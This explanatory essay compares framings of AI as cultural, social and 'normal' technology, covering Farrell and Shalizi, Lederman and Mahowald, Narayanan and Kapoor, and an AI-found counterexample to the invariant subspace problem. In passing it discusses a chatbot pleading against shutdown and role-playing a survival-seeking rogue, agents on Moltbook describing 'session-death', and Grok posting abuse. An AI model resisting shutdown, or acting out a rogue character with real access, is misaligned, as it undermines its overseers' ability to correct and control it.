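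### Summaries that coordinate strangers

Libraries and languages pass knowledge on. Markets and bureaucracies use summaries to coordinate people who will never meet. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of prices. A baker who sees that flour costs more will use less of it, without having to learn that there was a drought. Similarly, an election reduces millions of opinions to a result, and a census reduces each household to a few categories.

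Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a coarse-graining, a term from the study of complex systems for a simplified picture that leaves out some information. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Human societies of millions need summaries on a much larger scale.

Farrell and Shalizi draw their explanation from Herbert Simon, an economist, political scientist and AI pioneer. Simon held that people can't work out the best course of action in a complicated world, so they settle for one that is good enough and rely on institutions for much of the thinking. He saw computers and organisations as two ways of processing information. Shalizi recounts how, in January 1956, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell tested a program for proving theorems in logic before their electronic computer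 had arrived. Simon gave his wife, their three children and some graduate students a card each, containing one part of the program or of its memory. The group proved theorems by following the cards.

Nobody can recover the original details from a coarse-graining. People can't tell from a rise in the price of flour whether a drought or a war caused it. This loss of detail can be dangerous when people rely on the summary alone to make decisions. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks before 2008, which relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the growing trouble in the housing market.

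### Grading grain in Chicago

Farrell and Shalizi take their main example from William Cronon's history of nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants there wanted to sell grain to buyers all over the country, who couldn't inspect every load. They sorted the grain into a few broad grades, so that a buyer could order by grade and know roughly what would arrive. Merchants stored the grain in towers called elevators, whose owners stood between the farmers and the buyers and were free to mix one load with another.

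Some invented numbers show why that mattered. Suppose inspectors score grain out of 100. Grain scoring 80 or more is first grade and sells for $1.00 a bushel, and grain scoring 60 to 79 is second grade and sells for $0.90. One farmer brings 1,000 bushels that score 90, and another brings 1,000 that score 70. The elevator owner pays them $1,000 and $900. The owner then mixes the grain, and the mixture scores 80, so all 2,000 bushels sell as first grade for $2,000, which is $100 more than the owner paid.

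A grade shows whether a load of grain falls above or below a line, but not by how much. Anyone who could buy grain by the grade, mix it, and sell it by the grade again could profit from that difference. The farmer whose grain was above the line got nothing for the extra quality that made the mixture possible, while the farmer whose grain was below it sold at a discount what the elevator owner went on to sell at full price. Buyers received grain that met the grade, but was never much better. The whole trade benefited from having grades, which made the farmers' complaint harder to press. They believed the elevator owners were robbing them, but had difficulty organising against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain.

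### A model that summarises officials' reports

The same reasoning applies when a government uses a language model to monitor its own officials. Farrell and Shalizi discuss China, where leaders have trouble finding out what is happening below them. Senior officials have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, so provincial officials have manipulated the growth figures. A language model that reads reports from every district looks like a way around this problem.

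Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 reports a month and a model condenses them into five pages for the minister. The summary can reveal patterns that no one had time to look for. One district, however, mentions on page 17 of its report that a new type of vaccine refrigerator fails in very hot weather. The fault matters to the whole country, but it appears in only one report.

Statistical models tend to do worst on cases like this because developers train them to do well on average. Imagine that 98% of the training examples are familiar in kind and 2% are unusual. Some adjustment to the model would lower the error on the familiar examples by 1 point and raise it on the unusual ones by 40. The average error would change by

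(0.98 × −1) + (0.02 × 40) = −0.18

so training makes the adjustment, although the unusual cases become much worse. Farrell and Shalizi add that the model may give no sign that it is dealing with an unusual case. A clerk who meets a strange case may rethink the rule, while an automated system may apply the old rule with high confidence.

They expect any statistical AI to face this trade-off, however capable it becomes. The arithmetic supports their view of the direction of the pressure but doesn't show how strong it is. A larger model may have room to fit both kinds of example, and the ministry can ask for a separate list of anything odd. The ministry would have to test how many broken refrigerators would still go unnoticed.

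The people who could act on what the grades left out gained in Chicago, and the officials who learn what the model picks up may gain at the ministry. An official whose career depends on the summary can tell subordinates to write documents for the model to find. The grain merchants had written their grades down, but nobody can list what a language model ignores, which makes the summary harder to manipulate precisely and harder to correct. Citizens harmed by such a system may, like the farmers, find it difficult to say how. Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict whether ministers or their subordinates will benefit more, but they make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will prove less controllable than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

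One of the more clearly beneficial uses of language models is translating between jargons, which they do very well. The branches of the US armed forces, for example, use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense runs a programme to agree on terms. But two branches may use different words because they do things differently, and a smooth translation could hide that difference until an operation goes wrong.

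On bureaucracy, Farrell and Shalizi argue mainly against people who expect AI to replace it altogether, such as Bullock, Hammond and Krier, whose 2025 paper suggested that artificial general intelligence could carry out an administration's tasks efficiently and without emotion. Farrell and Shalizi answer that much administrative work consists of choosing between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the US agency that created jobs for the unemployed had to choose between relieving hardship at once and stimulating the economy, and no calculation could have settled how to weigh one against the other. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could find the correct balance. It is less reassuring if a ruler has already chosen a balance, because software that obeys orders might be enough to impose it.

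### Markets and states as imagined minds

People talk about markets being nervous and nations being jealous, and the law treats companies as persons for some purposes. Farrell and colleagues think this habit of treating large systems as persons explains much of the talk about AI agents. In their view, large systems are hard to think about, so people imagine characters instead, as they have always done in stories, and chatbots are successors to characters like Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

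Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, traced the idea to an essay that Shalizi wrote in 2010. Shalizi claimed that the Singularity, Vinge's moment of runaway change, had already happened in the industrial revolution. In his view, it had produced the inhuman intelligences of science fiction in the form of markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale and treat individuals as disposable. He wrote that these systems had a "drive" to expand, and apologised for the word, which he chose because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded even more human. In 2023 he and Farrell called markets and bureaucracies "shoggoths" in The Economist, after the monstrous servants that rebel against their masters in a story by H. P. Lovecraft. AI engineers had already borrowed the name for language models.

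If people readily see intentions in a market, their impression that a chatbot has intentions is only weak evidence that it is an agent. The impression could still be right, because the same tendency leads people to see intentions in other people, who do have them. Someone can also agree with Shalizi that AI has no intentions and remain just as worried about it, since Shalizi's monsters do a lot of harm without intending anything and Bostrom's argument about machines that gather resources requires only thin agency.

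### Four meanings of "cultural technology"

Writers who call AI a cultural technology don't all mean the same thing. Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (August 2025) distinguishes four views and deliberately does not choose between them. One way to compare them is to imagine a chatbot that begs its developers not to shut it down.

Farrell's own view, which he and Shalizi call "Gopnikism", treats culture mainly as useful knowledge that people gained by exploring the world and then handed on. On this view, the model has passed on the chatbot's plea from human writing, and the plea is evidence about that writing, not about the chatbot's wishes.

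Interactionists, who follow the anthropologist Dan Sperber, would study the developers who read the plea. People are quick to detect agents, which may help explain why so many societies have believed in gods. They also expect, from birth, that speech means something. So the plea is likely to move the developers even if nobody is behind it. Some interactionists think people's skill at spotting nonsense will protect them from AI misinformation. Others fear that people will miss a model's errors, because the model produces whatever is most plausible.

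Structuralists hold that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, without needing a speaker's intention or direct contact with things. Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* applies this theory to AI. Weatherby considers the plea a genuine piece of culture, though nobody meant it. Gopnik regards a model's distance from the physical world as a limitation, but Weatherby thinks this distance is what makes language models worth studying.

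The last view is role play, which Farrell takes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. They compare a chatbot to a player in a game of Twenty Questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start, but the model starts without one, and its answers gradually rule objects out until it has to name one that fits. Similarly, the model has no true self behind the character it plays. It can continue a conversation as any of a huge number of characters, and the conversation narrows them down. An AI that fights to survive is a stock character in science fiction, so talk of a shutdown may lead the model to play that character.

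The role-play view fits most easily with concern about AI agents, because a model that is playing a rogue can do real damage if scaffolding gives it real passwords. Shanahan also expects the difference between playing a purposeful character and being one to blur as AI systems do more in the world, and he thinks people might one day reasonably call some of them conscious. Gopnik's followers distinguish much more sharply between a stock of culture and a creature that explores the world.

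### Evans's later writing on AI agents

James Evans has since moved away from the position he shared in 2025. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, studied models that reason at length in writing before they answer. These models often wrote as if several people were arguing. When the researchers rewarded simpler models only for correct answers, the models began to do this more, without being asked to. The result is compatible with the article in Science, since a model trained on human arguments can imitate them. In that article, Evans and his co-authors had also suggested letting models with different perspectives debate each other.

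In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas kept much of the earlier argument but went considerably further. They too reject the idea of a single godlike machine, and they describe language models as the stored product of human communication. They write that a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand how those accounts affected the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. But they expect the future to come from "multitudes of socially intelligent minds", most of them not biological, and they say an intelligence explosion is already under way. They also hold that corporations and states act with a collective agency of their own, whereas Farrell and Shalizi deny that such institutions have anything like intentions.

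The same three writers published *The Silicon Interior*, an essay on AI agents' inner lives, with Antikythera. It describes Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another. The agents had coined terms for their own existence, such as "session-death" for the end of a conversation. Evans and his co-authors took this seriously enough to propose ways of giving agents lasting identities and some kind of legal personhood. They admitted that spam had overrun the site in little more than a week. On the 2025 account, "session-death" would be one more thing models had made from human writing about death.

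Evans thus remains interested in institutions but no longer refuses to describe AI systems as minds. Farrell and Shalizi have not made this change, and they were still building on the joint article in May 2026.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) also applies the study of institutions to AI agents without denying their agency. Törnberg asks what rules would make large groups of agents useful and keep them answerable to people. For a scientific journal written by AI agents, he suggests that operators should have to earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other papers. He would choose reviewers built on different models, since ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake. These rules require agents to respond to incentives, which is thin agency, but would work equally well whether or not the agents had intentions.

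### Agency, speed and power

Anyone who accepts the 2025 article as it stands has to deny that today's large models have thick agency. That denial describes particular systems, so new ones could make it out of date, as Farrell and colleagues allow.

Farrell and colleagues' view does not commit them to any forecast of how fast AI will change society. Print helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, but they think that Wikipedia, also a new cultural technology, may have limited effects. *Understanding AI as a social technology* disagrees with both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Farrell agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that societies adopt technologies slowly. He adds that adoption is slow because people must reorganise their lives and fight over who will benefit, and he thinks computer scientists have little to say about how such fights turn out.

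Farrell and Shalizi have seen AI forecasts do harm. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked a person close to the government's cost-cutting programme whether dismissing many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and make most of the jobs unnecessary. That was a reckless basis for policy, but a government deciding how many experts to train for the next decade has to assume something about how fast AI will advance, and the cultural-technology framing gives it little help in doing so.

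The framing is more definite about power. Writers and publishers need each other, but each profits when the other's work is cheap. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to intensify this old conflict, because a few companies own systems that can process nearly everything ever published. They expect people who can make full use of the models to gain influence at the expense of those who supply the data and those the models are used on.

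They leave open what will happen to culture. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of life, while Max Weber later feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life the same everywhere. A model that is most accurate about what is most common could make culture more uniform, as Weber feared, though developers could also build models that preserve many different perspectives. The outcome may depend largely on cost. Farrell and Shalizi expect control over AI to be less centralised if small, cheap models become able to do most of what large ones do.

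## Whether language models only pass on what people already wrote

In its strongest form, the library comparison is the claim that language models, like libraries, don't discover, mean or want anything. A library holds discoveries that other people made. Its books mean something because their authors meant something by them, and the library has no wishes about who reads them. Someone can accept one of these claims about language models without the others, because a machine might find a new theorem without wanting to.

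### Teapots and blocks

Yiu and colleagues tested whether models can discover things by giving them problems that young children can solve. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People often mention rulers and compasses together, but the teapot, though unrelated to geometry, is more useful here because its base can be traced. Children and adults mostly chose the useful object. The models were nearly as good as people at judging which objects belong together, but worse at choosing the one that would work.

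The other experiment was about cause and effect. A machine lights up when the right blocks are on it, and the player has to find out which blocks those are. Suppose there are three blocks, and the machine needs A and B together. No block works alone, so the player has to try pairs to find the rule. Nobody can look up the answer, because the researchers invented the machine. Children again did better than the models, and Yiu and colleagues concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to match a child.

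The tests used models from 2023, and the paper's title ends with "(yet)". Repeating the same puzzles today would prove little, since newer models may have been trained on text about them. AI agents can also now run the kind of experiment the children did. A model given only a description of the blocks can't move them, but an agent looking for the cause of a crash can switch off one line of a program, run it, and then try two lines together.

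### How copied words can make a new sentence

Language models constantly write new sentences, which libraries don't do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked whether the library comparison holds despite this difference. They named the view that language models are like libraries "bibliotechnism" and began by defending it.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the biographer meant him. The word in each printed copy of the book also refers to him, but only because of what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. Copies have it even when no one supervises the copying. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare.

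A program that drew single words at random from a pile of books would be copying in this sense. Each "Shakespeare" it printed would refer to the poet, but the strings of words would be gibberish. If it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that would be a fluke.

Another program might copy a whole sentence but change the name, printing "Barack Obama was born in 1564", for example. That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it has a meaning. The name comes from one source and the rest from another, and the program reliably preserves the structure that joins them.

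A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that language models preserve intelligibility rather than grammar. Models nearly always produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would surely produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence can therefore get its meaning from human writing even though no human wrote it, so the first challenge does not refute the library comparison.

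### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the reaction against the Terror. The description fits Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

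In a harder version, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so even the things the names refer to didn't exist until the model made them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this and asked what would follow if they could.

Defenders of the library comparison have to find a human intention elsewhere that gives the new name its meaning. It might come from the people who rated the model's replies, but models trained without such ratings also seem to write meaningfully. It might come from the developers, just as a thermometer can show a temperature nobody has thought of because its makers meant its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to chat and another built the same model only to score how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first model's words meant anything. The intention might also come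 from the person who typed the request, but a random text generator could produce the same request by chance, and the model could respond with the same story about Robespierre.

Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising explanation is that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because readers take it that way. But they worry that readers can make sense of words the wind has formed in sand just as easily, even though those words mean nothing. A defender of the library comparison could also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, but would then have to call an apparently meaningful story meaningless.

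This difficulty does not arise if the model is like a librarian, who can intend a name to refer to someone. If the model intended "Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, that explains the story and also predicts what the model will say next, such as that Starlight died by the guillotine.

### Belief as the best explanation

Lederman and Mahowald draw on interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. A good explanation is simple and predicts behaviour accurately across many situations, including ones that never arise.

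On this view, people have desires because explaining their behavior by what they want is much simpler than describing their cells, and it also helps predict what they will do. If someone walks into a café because they want coffee, we can predict that they will try the café next door if the first one is closed. By the same test, an apple doesn't want to reach the ground, because that explanation of its fall is no simpler than gravity and predicts less.

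Philosophers don't agree on interpretationism, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that even partial confidence in it should make a difference. Suppose someone gives it a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, cases like Marion Starlight raise the chance that models have beliefs from 40% to 80%. If it is false, the chance stays at 10%. The overall estimate then rises from

(0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.19

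to

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.31.

The numbers are invented, but the estimate rises for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true and that, if it is, such cases count in favour of beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald add that having beliefs is a modest achievement, since rabbits and spiders have them too.

The main objection to interpretationism is that a system's inner workings matter as well as its behavior. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast table of sensible conversations written in advance. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's, so interpretationism seems to imply that it has beliefs. But the people who wrote the table did all the thinking behind its replies.

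Nobody could build Block's machine. For a conversation of 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, its table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A language model fits on ordinary computers, so it must produce its replies by a much more compact method than looking them up. Whether that method includes anything like a belief depends on how the model works internally, and according to this objection, stories about Marion Starlight could not settle the question, however many there were.

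### A century-old problem in five pages

Mathematics is a harder test of the claim about discovery than the teapot example, because an open problem has no published proof to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. That paper's history is unusually well documented, so it is possible to separate what Claude read from what it added.

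A linear operator is a rule that moves all the points of a space together, as spinning a globe moves every city on it. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat region that the rule never moves points out of, such as the globe's axis, which stays where it is. Mathematicians use these regions to break a complicated operator into smaller pieces. With complex numbers and any finite number of dimensions above one, every operator has at least one invariant subspace besides the trivial ones, which are the zero point and the whole space.

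Since the 1930s mathematicians had asked whether this is still true in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space that keeps lengths and angles. The full question is whether every bounded linear operator T on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. "Bounded" means that there is a limit to how much T can stretch a vector relative to its length, and "closed" means that the subspace contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to.

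The written record contained no reliable answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that compact operators, which behave somewhat like finite-dimensional ones, have nontrivial invariant subspaces. Victor Lomonosov extended this in 1973 to operators that commute with a compact one. Per Enflo and Charles Read later found operators with no such subspace, though in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Enflo announced a proof of the same result in 2023.

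Claude proved that the answer is no. A model that merely repeated the latest papers would have been more likely to say yes.

### What Claude read and what it added

One of the problems in OpenAI's October release concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which are regions that stay fixed under an operator T and under every operator S that commutes with it (ST = TS). This requirement is stricter than staying fixed under T alone, so an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace is easier to build than one with no invariant subspace at all. OpenAI's model had built an operator of the first kind out of blocks.

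Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed the methods in 38 of the release's 372 families of problems, including this one. According to 网易's *Anthropic宣称攻克希尔伯特空间“不变子空间问题”，近百年数学悬案迎来AI反例？* (2026), a Chinese news report, an internal Claude model was already working on the invariant subspace problem when it read Xie's survey on 5 November, and it had its proof nine days later. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) likewise says that Claude borrowed the idea of building from blocks but devised its own way of joining them.

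The joining is crucial. OpenAI's construction keeps its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. A projection P flattens the whole space onto one region, as a lamp casts an object's shadow on a wall. If P commutes with T, then T(Px) = P(Tx) for every point x, so T sends every point of that region to a point in the same region, which makes the region an invariant subspace. This didn't interfere with OpenAI's aim, but an operator built this way could never settle the harder problem.

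Claude replaced the separation with links. It began with finite-dimensional operators that send every vector to zero when applied enough times, then repeatedly copied each block into a larger space and connected the copies by small changes. The changes had to be large enough to break up the invariant subspaces of the earlier stage, but small enough for the sequence of operators to converge to a bounded operator.

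To see why the final operator has no invariant subspace, suppose that it had one, M. Choose a non-zero vector u inside M and a non-zero vector v at right angles to everything in M. Applying T to u any number of times never leaves M, and neither does adding up multiples of the results. So for every polynomial p,

⟨p(T)u, v⟩ = 0,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is zero when two vectors are at right angles. Claude's paper proves that for this operator some polynomial always gives a value other than zero, so M can't exist.

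Claude took the blocks from OpenAI's model and took the question and the method of contradiction from human mathematicians. The linked copies, the estimates that make them work, and the theorem were new. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and helped Claude improve the writing.

The operator is also a good example of Lederman and Mahowald's second puzzle. It is a new object made by a model, and the paper names it and proves facts about it. The words "Hilbert space" get their meaning from human mathematicians, but nobody had referred to this operator before. A defender of the library comparison can still say that the readers gave the name its meaning.

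### What proof checking and reward add

Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply generate text. Proof checking provides an outside test of truth. Anthropic published its proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds or how many similar arguments people have published. Cowen and Gallardo's argument came from experts and still had a gap, which Lean is designed to catch.

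A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Anthropic listed several differences between the Lean version and the paper, including that the Lean version reaches the operator through a weaker kind of limit. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the outside group Go Check Yourself described running the proof through three checkers and unpacking every definition to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. When the group also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, the proof failed, as it should, because every operator on such a space has a non-trivial invariant subspace if the subspace can be missing some of its edge points.

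Training by trial and reward can build the same kind of test into the model itself. Shalizi describes a language model as a system fitted to reproduce the distribution of its training text, but he notes that developers can deliberately "tilt" that distribution, and that training on human ratings partly does so. In a standard version of reward training, the ideal result is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r/β),

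where y is a possible output, r is its reward and β sets how strongly rewards count. Suppose that out of 10,000 attempts at a hard problem, 9,990 follow a familiar approach that fails and ten follow an odd one that works. A checker gives a reward of 1 to the ten and 0 to the rest, and β makes e^(1/β) equal to 1,000. The ten attempts now weigh as much as 10,000, against 9,990 for the others, so about half of all new attempts will work.

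In this example, the training text made the odd approach possible but very unlikely, and rewards from the checker made it common. No rater had to know the answer. The result still depends on what people wrote, because reward can't strengthen an approach that the model never tries. But the model's use of an approach no longer reflects how often people wrote it, and after several rounds the model may regularly use combinations of steps that would have been extremely rare in its training text.

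Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the invariant subspace proof came from this kind of training, because Anthropic has not said exactly which model found it. But the formula shows why Shalizi's description fits a model that has only been pre-trained much better than one that has also been rewarded for correct proofs over months of training.

Mathematics also suits this method unusually well. A computer can check a proof without a physical test, but someone has to try a teapot to learn whether it will trace a good circle. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about discoveries in medicine or engineering, where each test may take weeks and the result may be ambiguous.

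### Recombination and what it concedes

Defenders of the cultural technology framing can reasonably reply that culture has always advanced by recombining what people had already recorded. Farrell and colleagues had already suggested that large models could reveal patterns that no single person can see, and "unprecedented connections" that would benefit science. An operator made by linking another model's blocks in a new way fits that description well.

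Xie's survey supports the reply, because the manuscripts repeatedly used established methods in new settings. One used a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a long-standing question about Thompson's group F, an object from algebra. Xie judged some other devices to be new, even where their parts were classical. One was in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. None of the 38 families contained a new foundational theory on the scale of those that have reorganised whole fields. These verdicts are provisional, because they come from AI readings of the manuscripts compared with whatever earlier work the search found. Some manuscripts also contained rediscovered ideas without citing the earlier work, as might be expected from a system that stores ideas apart from their sources.

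However, this reply makes it harder to call language models a cultural technology. Lederman and Mahowald describe a cultural technology, as Gopnik and others understand it, as something that is not itself responsible for new ideas. If recombination produces new theorems, language models don't meet that description. A defender who dismisses Claude's proof as mere recombination must also say the same of most human mathematics, which applies known methods in new places. The contrast Yiu and colleagues draw between machines that imitate and children who innovate then becomes a difference of degree that varies by subject.

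The view of AI as a cultural technology doesn't require that language models only pass on what people already wrote. Markets produce prices, which are information that no trader had. Simon's family and students, with their cards, found proofs that none of them had worked out alone. Farrell and colleagues included markets and bureaucracies in their comparison from the start, and a market is a better model than a card catalogue for a system that finds new proofs. Such a system is harder to reconcile with Shalizi's claim that large models offer stored intellect and not creative intelligence.

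A proof does little to challenge the claim that models don't want anything. It is evidence of a search that reliably leads towards a goal, which is thin agency. It isn't evidence that Claude cared how the search came out, just as a chess program's victory isn't evidence that it enjoys winning.

Discoveries also have to accumulate. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss the cultural ratchet, in which each generation starts where the last one stopped. They ask whether language models could "lock in" an innovation by recognising and explaining how it improves on earlier solutions. Claude's paper passes this test at least outwardly, since it acknowledges that it builds on OpenAI's construction and explains what it did differently.

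A language model can help discover something that its own weights don't record. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. As The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains, the conjecture was that a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much it stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge and the model found a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but can't be reversed this way. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that when Claude was asked a couple of days later what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, it replied that the premise was wrong and that no counterexample had been found. Its weights still held the old literature, and it would keep giving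 the old answer until someone retrained it or let it look up the new one.

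## AI as normal technology: from invention to everyday use

The normal technology framing is mostly about what happens after an AI advance, when someone has to make a product from it and people have to change their habits to use it. A language model can settle an old mathematical problem in nine days, but no hospital or factory works differently until both steps happen. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this framing in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

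Both claims depend on a chain of causes. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and many steps separate a laboratory's new model from a change in anyone's life. Each step takes time and gives companies, regulators and users a chance to influence the outcome. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called this chain the core of their thesis, more important than any particular forecast.

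### Four stages

The essay calls the development of new methods invention, the development of products innovation, and the spread of their use diffusion. The guide divides diffusion in two, because a person can learn to use a product alone, but organisations and laws usually change only when many people act together. Narayanan summarised the four stages in a talk for a World Bank conference:

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
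|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Models are capable but unreliable | Trials of how much users gain |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Learning, and concern about safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

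Success at one stage can be a poor guide to the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think people regularly overestimate AI's effects because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work.

At the first stage, the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but more papers need not mean more new ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, the sociologist who co-wrote the article in Science on cultural technologies. Chu and Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. This limit matters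 least of the four, since Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold however fast new methods arrived.

Products take longer to develop where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and the better data this produced improved the software further. That took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let the cars learn by crashing millions of times.

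The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by Scott Alexander, the doctor and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, and his co-authors, answered this and other parts of the essay. It pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If AI systems learned from as little data as people do, the loop could run much faster.

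But however quickly self-driving cars learn to drive safely, proving that they are safe takes many miles of driving. If a fleet covers n miles without killing anyone, we can be 95% confident only that its death rate is below about 3/n per mile. To show a rate below one death per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Simulation might reduce that distance, but regulators would first need evidence that the simulation was accurate.

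### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so hospitals would benefit from a warning before doctors notice it. Epic, an American maker of medical records software, sold a tool meant to give that warning. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

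Suppose 60 out of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the alarm goes off for 170 patients, including 20 of those 60. Doctors then have to check 150 patients who don't have sepsis, while 40 who do have it get no alert.

One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so in the old records used for testing, a prescription was an excellent sign of sepsis and in effect gave the tool the doctor's judgment. But the patients who most need the alarm are those whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, and they have no such prescription.

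Narayanan and Kapoor argue that careful organisations in dangerous settings prefer methods they understand, because it is hard to foresee in testing everything that could go wrong when a complicated model is used. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

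The AI Futures Project replied that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Doctors began asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for their hospitals to buy a prediction tool. After an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, yet millions of people went back to asking it factual questions once it returned. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that much of the use of AI in medicine is low-risk, such as transcribing dictated notes. They added that even asking for a second opinion on a diagnosis leaves the decision with the doctor, and can catch errors when the AI is unreliable.

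These positions are partly compatible. A doctor can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants software to order treatment by itself still has to satisfy regulators and insurers. The disagreement is about how much can change through informal use before any institution decides anything.

### Forty years of electric factories

Electricity is the main historical example for the fourth stage. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its motion to each machine. Builders had to arrange the machines around the shaft, regardless of where the materials needed to go next.

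At first, factory owners installed electric motors but kept the shafts and belts. According to *AI's three stage revolution*, an essay on the history of manufacturing, the old system still determined how the factory worked. Later, engineers gave each machine its own motor. Since a wire can go anywhere, they could then arrange the machines in the order the work followed. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that electrification took about 40 years to raise productivity, because the gains required redesigned factories as well as motors.

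Steam had been slow too. An article in the magazine of the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its gains came only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to have much effect before that. An industry's contribution to the growth of productivity is roughly

its share of the economy × its own productivity growth,

so if steam-powered industries made up 2% of the economy and became 10% more productive in a year, they would have added only 0.2%.

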